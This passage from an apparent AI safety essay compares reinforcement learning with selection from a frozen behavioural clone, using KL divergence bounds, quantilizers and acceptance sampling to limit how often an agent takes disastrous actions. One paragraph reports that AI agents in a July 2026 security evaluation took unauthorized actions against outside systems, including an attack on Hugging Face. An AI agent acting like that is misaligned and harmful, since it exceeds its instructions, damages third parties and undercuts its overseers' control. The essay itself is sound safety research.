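The strongest evidence against this concern suggests that reinforcement learning may stay fairly close to its starting model by itself. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. The reward recorded only success or failure. Reinforcement learning performed about as well on the new task as supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and the models lost much less of their older abilities.

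In one study, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, was a good predictor of how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test with images of digits, and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning produced less divergence because the model learns from its own outputs, which it was already fairly likely to produce, while supervised examples can pull it toward answers it would almost never have given. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the lower forgetting to learning from the model's own outputs rather than to the KL penalty.

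Suppose a clone succeeds with probability s, and a system keeps drawing from it until an attempt succeeds. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all policies that always succeed, this one has the lowest KL divergence from the clone. It makes each successful action 1/s times as likely as it was under the clone, which is what a quantilizer with q = s does when the goal distinguishes only success from failure. The researchers also prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy closest to the clone among those it can represent. If it can represent the redrawing policy, a clone that succeeds in half of its jobs could come to succeed in all of them while its harm at most doubled.

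This result is encouraging, but it depends on a reward with only two levels. If the reward is the number of gigabytes freed, training keeps favoring the highest-scoring actions even after every job has succeeded. The limit is also weak for hard tasks, since 1/s is a million if the clone succeeds once in a million attempts. A neural network also might not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

The experiments can't fill this gap, because they measured average divergence and performance on standard tests. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in 100 adds only 0.08 nats of divergence, which would be easy to miss. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models. DAPO dropped the KL term on the grounds that long reasoning training moves models far from where they started, which suggests that the results may not hold for every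 kind of training.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation took unauthorized actions against outside systems, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that capable agents can go beyond their instructions. It doesn't show whether a different base would have prevented this behavior, because nobody ran the same evaluation with agents that began as clones of operational records. It also doesn't show how much of the behavior came from the original text, from later training, or from how the evaluation was set up.

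### Selecting from a frozen clone

The alternative is to leave the clone unchanged and select among its samples when a job arrives. Choosing the best of 100 samples makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the clone. That limit stays the same however many jobs the system does, and developers don't have to inspect a new model to confirm it. To show that a fine-tuned model causes a disaster in fewer than one in 10,000 jobs, they would need about 30,000 test jobs without a disaster, and they would have to repeat the tests after every round of training.

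Work with human Diplomacy data suggests that this kind of selection can be worthwhile. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes an agent that takes up to 30 likely moves for each player from a frozen clone of human players and searches among them. With a λ of 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as the clone did and played much better. The search used a KL penalty, not a quantilizer, but it needed no reinforcement learning.

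The best of 100 samples comes from the top 1% of the base only 63% of the time. A system can instead set a minimum score that 1% of samples reach, then draw until a sample reaches it. This is a true quantilizer with q = 0.01. It needs 100 draws on average, though some jobs may take several hundred. The developers must also estimate the minimum score for each kind of job.

The main drawback is that the system must draw these samples for every job, while reinforcement learning makes most of its attempts once, during training. R1-Zero produced 512 attempts at each of its 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in all. A frozen clone that draws 100 samples per job would produce as many after 53,000 jobs. The real break-even point is later, because training also uses compute to update the model, but a large company would still reach it quickly. The samples can run in parallel, so the user need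 not wait 100 times as long. But scoring them in a simulator, or with a careful reviewer, may take more resources than drawing them.

Selection also can't find behavior that the clone never produces. The Minecraft clone never completed the sequence needed to smelt iron, a step on the way to a diamond pickaxe. No practical number of samples would have produced the pickaxe, while reinforcement learning built up the missing skills one at a time. This is a serious drawback for developers who want an agent to do things people rarely manage. For routine work that the clone already does reasonably well, 100 samples may be enough.

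To save computation, developers could train a second model to imitate the selected samples. As with Carey's clones of filtered records, selection doesn't multiply the second model's own error by 1/q, but developers still have to show that this error is small. Any further selection also has to use the original clone, because selecting from the second model would add another round of selection on top of the first.

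Another option is to keep both the frozen clone, with policy B, and a fine-tuned model, with policy P. The fine-tuned model proposes a complete plan a, and the system accepts it with probability

min(1, B(a)/(q P(a))).

If the system rejects the proposed plan, it samples once from the clone instead. The chance of proposing and accepting any given plan is then at most B(a)/q, and the fallback adds at most B(a), so no density ratio exceeds 1/q + 1. With q = 0.01, the limit is 101, and the system needs at most two samples per job instead of 100.

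This works only if the fine-tuned model has stayed very close to the clone. Suppose its plans are 1,000 words long and each word is, on average, 5% more likely than under the clone. A whole plan is then about 10^21 times more likely than under the clone. The system would reject nearly every proposal and act like the unmodified clone.
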